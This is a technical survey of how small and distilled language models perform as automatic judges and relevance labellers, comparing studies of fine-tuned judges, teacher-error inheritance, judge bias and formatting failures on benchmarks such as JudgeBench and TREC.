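All these judges did well on test sets that resembled their training data. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) also ran them on each other's tests, along with Auto-J, a 13-billion-parameter judge trained on human preference data. They added two tests that none of the four judges had trained for: MT-Bench, which uses two-turn conversations, and LLMBar, which includes four sets of misleading pairs. In each of these pairs, one answer follows the instruction and the other looks better only because it is longer or more fluent.

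| Judge | JudgeLM test (%) | PandaLM test (%) | Prometheus test (correlation) | MT-Bench (%) | LLMBar misleading pairs, average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | 82.4 | 68.2 | 0.40 | 48.7 | 31.1 |
| PandaLM 7B | 66.4 | 69.0 | 0.42 | 55.2 | 26.7 |
| Auto-J 13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | 0.61 | 51.7 | 28.3 |
| Prometheus 13B (7B on LLMBar) | 54.2 | 45.3 | 0.86 | 53.2 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 0.74 | 66.9 | 73.1 |

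JudgeLM nearly equals GPT-4 on its own test but trails it by 18 points on MT-Bench. Prometheus is excellent at scoring single answers but poor at comparing two, even when it scores each answer separately and the scores are then compared, as in the figures above. When it had to choose between the two answers directly, it got only 24.6% right on JudgeLM's test. PandaLM doesn't fit the pattern, because it was seven points below GPT-4 even on its own test.

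Prometheus outscores GPT-4 on its own test, but this isn't evidence that it grades better, because the test's correct scores came from an older version of GPT-4. The GPT-4 in the comparison was a version from November 2023, after Prometheus came out. Prometheus copies the older version's scores impressively well, better than the newer version does.

The LLMBar column is the most worrying. These four judges got between a quarter and a third of the pairs right, when guessing would get about half, so they seem to have learned to reward polish. On LLMBar's ordinary pairs they scored 53% to 70%, against 93.5% for GPT-4.

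Huang and colleagues also argue that the fine-tuned judges had lost the ability to follow instructions. When the prompt told Auto-J to look for factual errors, it spotted false answers to questions 58.3% of the time, compared with 59.6% under its standard prompt. JudgeLM and PandaLM kept to their usual format when asked to explain before giving a verdict. Most of the tests support the argument, but a prompt about safety raised Auto-J's accuracy on a safety benchmark from 71.8% to 86.9%. Worked examples in the prompt made JudgeLM much worse, but they also lowered GPT-4's score by eleven points, so this is weak evidence of a problem specific to fine-tuned judges.

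In their best experiment, they trained three new models on the same data to find out what the training had produced. The first was a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna that wrote out its verdict, and the second was the same Vicuna with a simple classification layer in place of its text output. The third was DeBERTa, an encoder about a twentieth of the size, which reads a text and outputs a label but can't write. On JudgeLM's test, the three scored 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3%. On Prometheus's test, their scores correlated at 0.95 to 0.98 with one another but at only about 0.63 with GPT-4's.

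Huang and colleagues conclude that a fine-tuned judge is a classifier for one task, which fits the results in the table well. Vicuna should have beaten DeBERTa comfortably if judging drew on a chatbot's general knowledge and reasoning, but it did not. Their conclusion also suggests that a much smaller model would often be good enough.

### Why these judges scored so low on JudgeBench

Random guessing would score about 25% on JudgeBench's hard questions under the benchmark's two-order scoring. PandaLM scored 13.1% and Auto-J 36.6%. JudgeLM scored 25.1% with 7 billion parameters and 35.7% with 33 billion. The 7-billion-parameter version of Prometheus 2 scored 34.9%.

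Much of the shortfall came from judges failing to give a usable verdict. PandaLM declared a tie in 479 of 700 comparisons. The 7-billion-parameter JudgeLM gave inconsistent verdicts on 60% of pairs when the order of the answers changed. Both judges could read only 2,048 tokens, so Tan and colleagues had to cut off the beginnings of long answers, which makes derivations much harder to check.

Fine-tuning was not the cause. Mistral 7B, which Prometheus 2 was built on, scored about 7% without that fine-tuning. With one prompt it chose the first answer in 624 of 700 comparisons, and with another it rated 618 as ties.

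Better starting models helped more. In 2024 the company Skywork released judges built on Llama 3.1. Fine-tuning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 40.9% to 53.4% and the 70-billion-parameter model's from 52.3% to 57.4%. The 8-billion-parameter judge seems to beat older ones mostly because it is more consistent. It gave contradictory verdicts on 19% of pairs, compared with 40% for the larger version of Prometheus 2. On the remaining pairs, each was right about two thirds of the time. Those pairs were probably easier, and Prometheus 2 had more of the hard ones excluded, so the comparison somewhat overstates its relative accuracy. Skywork trained on a mixture of public and private data, so it is unclear how far its judges count as distilled.

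Tan and colleagues were more hopeful about reward models, which give each answer a score instead of a written verdict. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model reached 62.3%, and they take this as evidence that a weak model with special training can judge a stronger one. It may be, but a reward model scores each answer separately, so the order of the answers can't affect the result. Guessing would earn it 50%, compared with 25% for a model that writes verdicts, so its 21-point gain over the original Llama model is partly due to an easier test.

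### A labeller for company search

Most of the more convincing results since then have come from developers who train the student for one labelling task and don't expect it to do anything else.

Huang, Schussheim and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Small Language Models as Efficient Enterprise Search Relevance Labelers*, needed labels for searches through a company's own files. Such searches are hard to label because a query like "iris project date" could refer to a project or a colleague, and privacy rules often keep people from reading the real queries. The team, mostly at Microsoft, therefore made up its own:

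1. GPT-4o wrote queries for 1,500 internal documents, following patterns common in real searches, such as an author's name followed by a file name. A further prompt revised the queries to make them more varied.
2. A keyword search found four other documents for each query. Some were relevant, and others only shared a few words with it.
3. GPT-4o scored every pair of query and document from 0 to 4.
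4. If GPT-4o gave a 0 or 1 to the document that had inspired the query, it scored the pair again. The team kept the pair if the low score held and discarded the query if it didn't.
5. Phi-3.5 Mini, a small Microsoft model, trained on the scores without any explanations, along with public search data that included about 4,000 human labels.

The test used 923 pairs that trained people had labelled. For every two documents found for the same query, the team checked whether the model's labels matched the human labels on which was more relevant, or on whether the two were equally relevant. Phi-3.5 Mini's accuracy rose from 42.2% before training to 63.8% after it, while GPT-4o, its teacher, scored 62.6%. The test covers only 228 queries. The team's statistical analysis was designed to test only whether the student is no worse than the teacher, and it supports that claim.

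Nearly all the improvement came from the made-up company queries. Training on the public data alone left accuracy at 42.9%. Increasing the made-up examples from 14,000 to 24,000 made little difference. Revising the queries added 1.4 points when the models compared differed only in the revision. The team reports a gain of almost three points, but the two models it compares also differed in whether they had trained on a set of 20 general search tasks.

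The team first trained Phi-3.5 Mini to write the queries too, but this failed because the model kept writing relevant queries when asked for irrelevant ones. A model of this size could learn to recognize an irrelevant query more easily than it could learn to write one.

### An even smaller judge

If a distilled judge is really a classifier, there is little reason to give it billions of parameters. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder with 210 million parameters to decide whether an answer matches a reference. Nvidia's Nemotron-Super-v1.5 labelled answers from 36 open models to 15 benchmarks as correct or incorrect. The encoder trained on about a million labelled answers from seven of the benchmarks in around 20 hours of GPU time. A tenth of the data was enough for multiple-choice and mathematics questions.

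The encoder's labels matched Nemotron's on 97.7% of multiple-choice answers, 93.9% of mathematical ones and 89.2% of answers to questions about a passage. The usual low-compute alternative is a program that finds the words "Final answer" and compares what follows with the reference. Its labels matched Nemotron's on 88.8%, 87.3% and 73.0%, respectively.

The encoder also held up well on the eight benchmarks it had not trained on. On the seven it had trained on, it was never more than half a point behind the better of two much larger off-the-shelf judges, Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B, and it was clearly ahead on SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension. On the other eight it was always behind, by between 0.3 and 4.3 points. Huang, Qu and colleagues found the same pattern, but here it is so mild that most users could ignore it, probably because matching an answer to a reference is much the same task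 from one benchmark to the next.

The percentages measure agreement with the teacher, which sometimes errs. People agreed with Nemotron on 97.5% of 3,212 labels. If the encoder copies all of Nemotron's mistakes, its 97.7% on multiple choice falls to 95.2% when measured against people. If it disagrees with Nemotron only where Nemotron is wrong, the figure rises to 99.8%. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues give a formula for the correction:

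accuracy against people = agreement with teacher × teacher's accuracy + (1 − agreement with teacher) × (1 − teacher's accuracy)

This gives 95.3%, close to the worst case. The formula cautiously assumes that the student is equally likely to disagree with the teacher whether the teacher is right or wrong. The encoder is still very accurate under this assumption.

The same study retested JudgeLM three years later. The 7-, 13- and 33-billion-parameter versions scored 57%, 61% and 67% on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, where the encoder scored 98.5%. A judge 150 times larger than the encoder did far worse because it had been trained to compare two answers, and this test required it to grade one.

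### Learning from people instead

A small model can also learn from human labels, which don't carry over the larger model's mistakes. But people are slow and expensive, so there are usually far fewer human labels.

Wang and Lee (2026), in *More Human, More Efficient*, used 97 questions about Singapore's prison service, with seven answers to each from small open models. Experts scored every answer twice, from −2 to 2, on six criteria such as clarity and relevance. Wang and Lee then used the scores to train a compressed version of Qwen3 1.7B that runs on an ordinary graphics card. To make more training examples from the same data, they reworded the prompts, shuffled the order of question, context and answer, and hid random words.

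The trained model agreed with the experts at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.58. GPT-5-mini, the best of the GPT models Wang and Lee tried, reached 0.25 without any examples. But they made the altered copies before splitting the data into training and test items, so some test items may be near-duplicates of training items. Training without altered copies gave 0.43 to 0.44, a safer estimate that is still well above GPT-5-mini's score.

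The comparison is also a little unfair to the GPT models. The meaning of "Clarity: 1" depended on how these experts interpreted it, and only the small model had seen hundreds of examples of how they used the scale. The small model again won by a wide margin on a public data set of emotions in text, with 82% accuracy against 52% for the best GPT model. When a task has its own conventions, training a small model on a few hundred careful human labels may work better than using a very capable model that has to guess those conventions.

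### Training on reasoning

A student can learn from a teacher's reasoning instead of its labels, but the effect on its judging is less predictable. Phi-4-reasoning is Phi-4 trained further on worked solutions from o3-mini, so comparing the two is close to a controlled experiment. Laddha and colleagues tested both as judges.

The gain was large on MT-Bench conversations, which have no reference answer. Phi-4's scores had a rank correlation of 0.21 with those of two very large models, while Phi-4-reasoning's had a correlation of 0.57, the highest of all 16 judges. With only 80 conversations, either figure could be off by 0.15 or 0.2, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be chance. Phi-4's correlation was oddly low, though, since Qwen3 4B reached 0.43 with less than a third of the parameters. The reasoning training may have fixed a weakness specific to Phi-4, in which case other models might gain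 less. Phi-4-reasoning may also have become more like the two very large models, at least one of which reasons before it answers, without becoming a better judge.

Reasoning training made Phi-4 slightly better at checking answers against a reference when the token limit was the same. With 8,192 tokens, Phi-4-reasoning was right 88.2% of the time and Phi-4 was right 87.2% of the time. However, Phi-4 scored 89.6% when it gave a ten-token verdict. The training's main drawback is that Phi-4-reasoning can't give short verdicts, which suit this task.

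The result was reversed for the smaller pair. With the same token limit, Phi-4-mini scored 87.6% and Phi-4-mini-reasoning 83.3%. Unparseable outputs explain at most 1.5 points of that difference, so most of it must come from worse judgment. Besides being trained differently, the reasoning models in these comparisons ran at a higher temperature than the ordinary ones. That could account for some of the small differences, but probably not for a four-point drop or a correlation that nearly triples.

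### Which mistakes the student inherits

A student model is more likely to learn its teacher's systematic mistakes than its random ones. For example, two teachers might each label 1,000 film reviews, 100 of them sarcastic, with 90% accuracy. The first makes its mistakes at random, so about 90 of the sarcastic reviews still have the right label, and a student can learn the correct pattern from them and become more accurate than its teacher. The second labels every plain review correctly but labels every sarcastic one by its literal meaning, and its student learns to do the same. Training on another million of this teacher's labels would only make the student more confident in that mistake.

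Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, put this into a formula:

student's expected error ≈ KL(truth ‖ teacher) + average of KL(teacher ‖ student)

KL divergence, which also appears in distillation, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The right-hand term shrinks as the student trains on more labels. The other term depends only on how far the teacher is from the truth, so more of the teacher's labels can't reduce it. Accuracy therefore levels off earlier with a model's labels than with correct ones.

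The filter that Microsoft used on its search queries catches only random mistakes. Scoring a suspicious pair again shows when GPT-4o labels it inconsistently, but a pair that GPT-4o misjudges the same way twice goes into the training data.

Lu and Smith tested the idea on RoBERTa, a small encoder, with labels from the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. They trained RoBERTa five times on each set of labels and measured stability as Krippendorff's alpha between the five classifiers.

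| Data set | Accuracy (%), original labels | Accuracy (%), 3B labels | Accuracy (%), 7B labels | Alpha, original labels | Alpha, 3B labels | Alpha, 7B labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 93.8 | 93.3 | 93.0 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Product categories | 96.3 | 66.1 | 92.7 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Political manifestos | 83.6 | 66.0 | 71.5 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Offensive tweets | 91.1 | 86.9 | 83.9 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

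For film reviews, a model's labels were nearly as good as the original labels. On the manifestos, the classifiers lost at least 12 points of accuracy and often classified the same text differently, although they had all trained on the same labels.

Lu and Smith stress that a larger labelling model did not eliminate the instability. It reduced instability on two data sets and increased it on the other two. Its effect on accuracy was also mixed, with a 27-point gain on product categories and a 3-point loss on tweets. Both labelling models are small and belong to the same family, so the experiment can't show what a much more capable teacher would do. Lu and Smith suggest that students are least stable where the teacher's labels are furthest from the truth, but they say they haven't worked out the theory.

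Inheritance is clearest in the tweets. With labels from the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell by 7 points and macro-F1 by 19. Macro-F1 gives every category equal weight, however rare it is, so most of the damage was in the rare categories. Lu and Smith read through the errors and found that Qwen and RoBERTa both did badly on these categories.

To reduce the harm from a teacher's uncertain labels, Xia and colleagues (2025) developed CanDist, which prompts the teacher to list every label it considers possible. A small model then trains on these lists and learns to choose one label. If the teacher is uncertain whether a message expresses anger or annoyance, a forced choice will often be wrong, while the list "anger, annoyance" probably contains the right answer. The student can learn the difference from other messages that clearly express one or the other. Xia and colleagues support the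 method with a theoretical argument and tests on six text classification tasks. It should help when the teacher is uncertain, but it can't do much about labels that are confidently wrong.

### Judges that favour their relatives

Shared training can also bias a comparison between two systems. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on GPT-4o's answers, then uses GPT-4o to compare it with a rival trained on a different model's answers. GPT-4o may rate the company's chatbot higher because its writing resembles GPT-4o's own. Li and colleagues (2025) named this problem preference leakage. They studied cases where the judge and the model that wrote the training data were the same, where one had learned from the other, and where both came from the same family. Judges tended to favour the systems trained on that data. This bias is harder to notice than self-enhancement bias because the judge is not grading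 its own text and users may not know what a chatbot was trained on.

A distilled judge could make this bias even harder to detect. If GPT-4 favours chatbots that learned from it, a small open model that copies GPT-4's verdicts may well favour them too, and users couldn't tell from the model's name. Testing the small model against GPT-4's labels can't reveal the bias, because GPT-4 shares it. The test needs labels from people, like the 923 pairs in the company search study, or at least from a model of an unrelated family.

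## Are small models good enough to label search results?

Small models' labels are often good enough to separate good search systems from bad ones, even when many individual labels are wrong. The labels are much less dependable for choosing between two good systems, but this is difficult for much larger models too.

### What the labels are for

Researchers use test collections to compare search systems. A test collection consists of documents, queries, and relevance judgments, which record how well a document meets the need behind a query. The design dates from the 1960s. The best-known collections come from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs. Its trained assessors can't label millions of documents for every query, so they label mainly the ones that competing systems rank near the top.

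Most of the studies below use TREC's Deep Learning track, in which systems search for short passages that answer web queries. Assessors grade each passage from 0 to 3. A passage graded 0 is unrelated to the query, and one graded 1 is related but doesn't answer it. A passage graded 2 contains some answer, which may be unclear or buried in other material, and one graded 3 is devoted to the query and answers it exactly.

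The grades give each system a score, usually nDCG@10 (normalized discounted cumulative gain), which covers its first ten results:

DCG@10 = Σ (grade at rank i) / log₂(i + 1)

A passage with a grade of 3 adds 3 points to the total if it is in first place but only 1.5 if it is in third. Dividing the total by the highest total any order could give produces a score between 0 and 1, and systems are ranked by their average score over all queries.

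Researchers mostly use Kendall's tau to compare a ranking of search systems based on a model's labels with one based on human labels. Tau is the share of pairs of systems that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the share that are in opposite orders. A tau of 0.9 means that 5% of the pairs are in opposite orders.

### Bad labels and a good ranking

Suppose two search systems each return ten results per query for 100 queries, and no result appears in both. People would mark 600 of system A's 1,000 results as relevant, and 500 of system B's.

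A careless labeller gets one label in five wrong, whichever system the result came from. It marks 480 of A's 600 relevant results and 80 of its 400 irrelevant ones as relevant, so A scores 560. B has 500 relevant and 500 irrelevant results, so it scores 400 + 100 = 500. A still scores higher than B, even though about 400 of the 2,000 labels are wrong.

A second labeller makes only 120 mistakes, but in all of them it marks an irrelevant result from B as relevant. This raises B's score to 620, which beats A. The second labeller's kappa with people is 0.88 and the careless one's is 0.60, so the labeller with the better kappa gets the ranking wrong.

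Careless errors also do some harm. They shrink A's lead from 100 results to about 60, which is still large enough to detect. A true lead of 10 would shrink to about 6, though, and random variation in the errors would typically move the difference by about 18, so the labels would not reliably identify the better system.

### One prompt, five models

UMBRELA is an open reproduction of a labelling prompt from Microsoft's Bing search engine. The prompt has the model consider what the searcher probably wants, how well the passage matches that, and how trustworthy the passage is, then give a single grade. UMBRELA's developers used GPT-4o. *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (Farzi and Dietz, 2025) tested the same prompt on four open models, all from 2024 or earlier. The kappas below are for all four grades.

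| Model | Kappa, 2019 | Kappa, 2020 | Kappa, 2023 | Tau, 2019 | Tau, 2020 | Tau, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.361 | 0.351 | 0.308 | 0.893 | 0.943 | 0.911 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.360 | 0.358 | 0.262 | 0.898 | 0.940 | 0.929 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.266 | 0.247 | 0.233 | 0.869 | 0.911 | 0.946 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.108 | 0.115 | 0.187 | 0.894 | 0.870 | 0.931 |
| FLAN-T5-large (0.8B) | 0.050 | 0.036 | 0.062 | 0.862 | 0.717 | 0.868 |

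(GPT-4o's 2023 figures appear to come from all 82 queries and the other models' from a sample of 25, so the first two years give a cleaner comparison.)

Llama 3 8B's kappa was about a third of GPT-4o's in 2019 and 2020, but in 2019 the two models' rankings of search systems were equally close to the human ranking. Farzi and Dietz conclude that a small model may be enough to rank systems, but that anyone who needs the labels themselves, for example to train a search engine, should use a large one.

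That advice is reasonable, but the differences in ranking are larger than the tau values suggest. The 59 systems of 2020 form 1,711 pairs. GPT-4o's labels put about 49 of them in the wrong order, Llama 3 8B's about 111, and FLAN-T5-large's about 242. The prompt may explain part of FLAN-T5-large's poor result, since the model had done better with shorter prompts in earlier tests.

### Forty-two sets of labels

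A good method can make up for a small model. In the LLMJudge challenge of 2024, eight teams labelled the same 4,423 pairs of query and passage from TREC 2023, with whatever model and method they liked. Rahmani, Siro and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, compared the resulting 42 sets of labels, including these:

| Model | Method | Kappa | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | UMBRELA prompt | 0.286 | 0.901 |
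| Llama 3 8B | Trained on earlier TREC labels | 0.282 | 0.918 |
| Llama 3 8B | Trained on earlier TREC labels by another team | 0.176 | 0.952 |
| Llama 3 8B | Four criteria, then a final grade | 0.183 | 0.948 |
| Llama 3 70B | Filter, then average of three scores | 0.265 | 0.935 |
| GPT-4o | Filter, then average of three scores | 0.239 | 0.897 |
| Llama 3 8B | Filter, then average of three scores | 0.201 | 0.888 |
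| FLAN-T5-large | Ten questions about the passage | 0.078 | 0.828 |

One Llama 3 8B entry nearly matched the best GPT-4o entry on kappa. The Llama entry had the advantage of training on human labels from 2019 to 2022, while the GPT-4o entry used only a prompt.

Llama 3 8B also produced the best ranking among the methods without such training, using a method that first grades the passage on exactness, coverage, topic and context, then asks the model for an overall grade. Its labels were not good. It gave a 2 to 2,213 passages, while people gave a 2 to only 808. But it reproduced the human ranking better than any GPT-4o entry. Another Llama entry never used the top grade and still reached a tau of 0.944.

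The five trained entries, all based on Llama 3 8B, varied widely, with kappas from 0.147 to 0.282 and taus from 0.835 to 0.952. Two teams added the challenge's practice labels to the older TREC labels, and agreement with people fell on both measures for both teams. Training on the practice labels may have made the models reject too many results, since 62% of those labels were 0, compared with 45% of the test labels.

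The clearest evidence on size comes from the team that used the same procedure with three models. The 70-billion-parameter Llama scored higher on both kappa and tau than the 8-billion-parameter model and GPT-4o. In one of the organizers' tests, replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 raised kappa from 0.13 to 0.23 but left tau unchanged at 0.927. The test had only 25 queries, so differences of a few hundredths may be due to chance.

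Splitting the task into steps also helped GPT-4o mini, OpenAI's cheaper model. In *Multi-stage Large Language Model Pipelines Can Outperform GPT-4o in Relevance Assessment*, Schnabel, Trippas and colleagues (2025) had it first decide whether a passage was relevant at all and then grade only the relevant ones. Its Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.359 to 0.425, just above the 0.408 that GPT-4o reached with a single prompt. GPT-4o still scored slightly higher on kappa, and its alpha rose to 0.452 with two steps.

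### Judges that resemble the systems they grade

A judge might make one-sided mistakes, like those favouring system B, when it grades a search system that contains a language model similar to itself.

In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind with four Gemini models that are now well out of date. For each query, they took the top 100 passages from BM25, a classic keyword-matching method, and had seven language-model rankers reorder them. They also made six "oracle" rankings from the human labels, one perfect and five with deliberate errors.

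The perfect ranking scored 0.892 under the human labels for 2019, and the best language-model ranker scored 0.747. Under Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels, the perfect ranking scored 0.864, and all seven language-model rankers scored higher, from 0.881 to 0.947. Across all 14 rankings, the tau between the two sets of scores was 0.08, about what random shuffling would give.

Balog and colleagues call this a clear bias towards rankers built on language models. It may be, but the comparison favours the oracles, which sort passages by the human labels and so get a perfect score from those same labels. A second group of human assessors would also have given the oracles a lower score. The rankers and the judge may make the same mistakes, or they may both identify relevant passages that the assessors missed. New human labels for the disputed passages would help to decide between these explanations.

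Other evidence suggests that favouritism exists but varies in size. Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, compared GPT-4's labels with human ones on the systems from TREC 2023. GPT-4's labels generally raised nDCG scores by roughly 0.2. Systems built on GPT models gained a further 0.03 on mean average precision (MAP), which treats each passage as simply relevant or not, but had no clear extra gain on nDCG. A general rise does little harm to the ranking of systems, but it makes the scores misleading unless some human labels are available to correct them.

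The favouritism is easiest to see when the judge is itself a ranker. In *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) used eight rankers as judges and had each one grade all eight. Each tended to rate itself highest, which is unsurprising because the same model both sorted the passages and labelled them. The judges also favoured other rankers from their own family. The 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter versions of RankLLaMA each ranked the other second.

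People can also exploit a judge on purpose. Balog and colleagues describe a search entry that Clarke and Dietz built to score well under a publicly known labelling method. It ranked fifth by the automatic labels and 28th by the human ones.

In the Gemini experiment, a very small judge, Gemini 1.0 Nano, produced useless labels, with a kappa of about 0 in both years. Gemini 1.5 Flash is also distilled, but it agreed with people better than the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro did. For 2019, kappa on four grades was 0.27 for Flash and 0.20 for Pro, and the two models were equal when Balog and colleagues merged the grades into two. Knowing that a model is distilled therefore helps little in predicting how well it labels search results.

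### Telling the labeller what the searcher wants

LLM judges are usually too generous. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Mackenzie (2026) found that models consistently overrated passages that didn't meet the searcher's need, often with high confidence, and that a passage's length and wording could affect their ratings. One possible reason is that most automatic labelling gives the model only the query, whereas TREC, in its traditional collections, gives human assessors a description of what the searcher wants and a narrative defining what counts as relevant.

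Keller, Fröbe and colleagues (2026), in *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments*, tested whether models need this information too. They first compared newer open models with the older closed ones. On Robust04, a TREC collection from 2004 with full statements of each need, GPT-4.1 had a kappa of 0.64 when results were labeled only as relevant or irrelevant. All but two of the open models matched or beat it, and the best reached 0.80. On the 2019 and 2020 queries, labeled on a four-grade scale, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had kappas of 0.41 and 0.39, compared with 0.36 and 0.35 for GPT-4o.

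The four models in the main experiment have 21 to 117 billion parameters, so they are not small by the usual measure. But each uses only about 3 to 5 billion of them for any one token, so they take less compute to run than their total size suggests.

The table gives gpt-oss-120b's kappa with different descriptions of the need. The last row is the best result for each collection.

| What the judge saw | Robust04 | 2019 | 2020 |
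|---|---|---|---|
| TREC's own version (full statement for Robust04, query only for 2019 and 2020) | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Statement that a model wrote from the query | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Statement that a model wrote from the query and example passages or documents | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

A model given only the query has to infer what the searcher wanted. Writing out the inferred intent at length made little difference on the 2020 data and slightly lowered kappa on the 2019 data. Giving the model examples of relevant and irrelevant results raised kappa, but this requires a few human labels per query. One example of each produced most of the gain.

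With fuller statements, the models also marked fewer passages relevant. Given the query alone, the four models marked 71% of the 2019 passages relevant. Given a full statement, they marked 60%, still well above the 44% that people marked.

Keller and colleagues report that kappa varied more with the statement than with the model used as judge, but this comparison includes statements written from irrelevant documents alone, which were nearly useless. When they compared only statements written from the query, with or without examples, the choice of judge explained 78% of the variation in kappa on Robust04, and the best judge scored about 0.23 higher than the worst. A human-written statement can still raise kappa more than a change of model, since gpt-oss-120b scored 0.25 higher with one than with a statement guessed from the query.

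### The same labels under different measures

The same set of labels can produce a good ranking by one measure and a bad one by another. *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (Mohtadi, Roitero and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with Llama 3.1 8B on full texts and on summaries of about 80 or 120 tokens written by GPT-4o. It measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalizes near misses less than larger errors. On the 2019 queries, GPT-4o's kappa was about 0.58 with both the full texts and the shorter summaries, while Llama's was 0.34 with the full texts and 0.36 with the shorter summaries.

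Summaries therefore did not reduce agreement there, but they made Llama's labels erratic. On the 2020 queries, Llama labeled 30% of the texts as 0 when given 80-token summaries and 63% when given 120-token ones. People labeled 68% as 0.

With the shorter summaries, Llama's labels produced a tau of 0.90 on nDCG@10 but only 0.60 on MAP. With the longer ones, tau was 0.86 on nDCG@10 and 0.92 on MAP. The tau on MAP was probably low with the shorter summaries because MAP here counted every grade above 0 as relevant. When a labeller accepts 70% of the texts, MAP can barely distinguish between systems, while nDCG can still use the difference between a grade of 1 and a grade of 3. Results also varied by measure in an earlier study, *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026), where models' labels gave rankings similar to the human ones on nDCG but not on precision or recall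 over the first ten results.

Tau also depends on which systems are in the ranking. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites experiments in which it fell to about 0.51 among the 20 best systems, although 0.8 and above is common for full sets of systems. A typical TREC track includes many weak systems that almost any labeller can rank below the strong ones. These easy pairs raise tau, but they are absent when someone is choosing between two versions of a good search engine.

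### Does size predict either kind of agreement?

Model size predicts label agreement fairly well when the prompt stays the same and the models are otherwise similar, like the two Llama models in Farzi and Dietz's test. It is a much weaker predictor for models trained to recognize relevance.

The effect of model size is clearest in Meng and colleagues' rankers, because each family comes in several sizes. Over the five tracks from 2019 to 2023, the average kappa of monoT5, an older family, rose from 0.31 with 220 million parameters to 0.36 with 3 billion, and its average tau on MAP rose from 0.83 to 0.88. Rank1, a newer family trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces about search results, averaged a kappa of 0.43 and a tau of 0.90 with both 7 and 32 billion parameters. GPT-4o with the UMBRELA prompt averaged a kappa of 0.46 and a tau of 0.91.

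A 7-billion-parameter judge with the right training can come close to GPT-4o, and Microsoft's small labeller for company search matched its GPT-4o teacher. An off-the-shelf 8-billion-parameter Llama isn't reliable for individual labels, even if its rankings look good.

How closely a model's labels reproduce the human ranking of search systems is only loosely related to the model's size. A high Kendall's tau over a whole TREC track is weak evidence that the labels can separate systems that perform almost equally well. A better test is to have people label some of the results on which the leading systems differ, then check whether the model's labels rank the same system first.

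## When do small models fail to follow grading instructions?

Small models almost always follow an instruction to give a one-word verdict in English. They fail far more often when the prompt asks for several verdicts in a fixed layout. They can also return a valid label after grading by the wrong criterion.

A program can count visible failures, in which the judge returns no label, a label outside the scale (such as a 6 when the maximum is 5), an empty explanation, or reasoning that hits the token limit before reaching a verdict. Other failures are hidden because the label looks valid but the judge applied a different criterion, or because the label contradicts the judge's explanation. Someone has to read the explanations or compare the labels with trusted ones to find these.

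### How often the label is missing

Laddha and colleagues had models judge answers against a reference and measured the instruction-following rate, the share of outputs from which their parser could extract a verdict. The rate was above 99.8% for all the top judges, so almost all their errors were wrong labels. With ten tokens, Llama 3.2 1B's rate was 94.0%, but missing verdicts still made up only about a tenth of its errors.

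Those rates come from an easy prompt and a lenient parser, which fell back on the last "correct" or "incorrect" anywhere in the text. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) set a harder task, with 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. For each pair, the judge had to pick the better answer or declare a tie on each of five criteria: relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The table gives the share of outputs in exactly the requested format, and the share of expected verdicts that a more tolerant parser could recover.

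| Judge | Exact format, five criteria at once (%) | Valid verdicts, five at once (%) | Valid verdicts, one criterion per call (%) | Valid verdicts, five with explanations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 31.6 | 62.7 | 69.3 | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42.4 | 73.2 | 94.0 | 89.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.4 | 74.3 | 76.1 | 74.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 61.2 | 87.6 | 86.8 | 92.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.6 | 97.9 | 81.0 | 83.5 |
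| GPT-4o mini | 98.1 | 99.3 | 99.9 | 98.2 |
| GPT-5 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.8 |

In the earlier study, the three small models in this table gave a readable one-word verdict more than 99.9% of the time. Several things changed at once between that study and this one, including the number of verdicts, the option of a tie and the languages. The number of verdicts clearly mattered for Qwen2.5 7B, because its rate of readable verdicts rose by 21 points when it judged only one criterion per call.

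The other differences are harder to interpret. When Mikhailov and colleagues only swapped the order of the two answers, the rate for five verdicts at once fell from 97.9% to 71.9% for Llama 3.1 70B and rose from 62.7% to 79.3% for Phi-4-mini. Answer order shouldn't affect formatting that much. The team ran every model through OpenRouter, an outside service, so part of the variation may come from how OpenRouter ran them.

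Llama 3.1 8B also left out some required explanations. It explained 77% of its verdicts when it had to explain five at once, and 98% when it explained one at a time.

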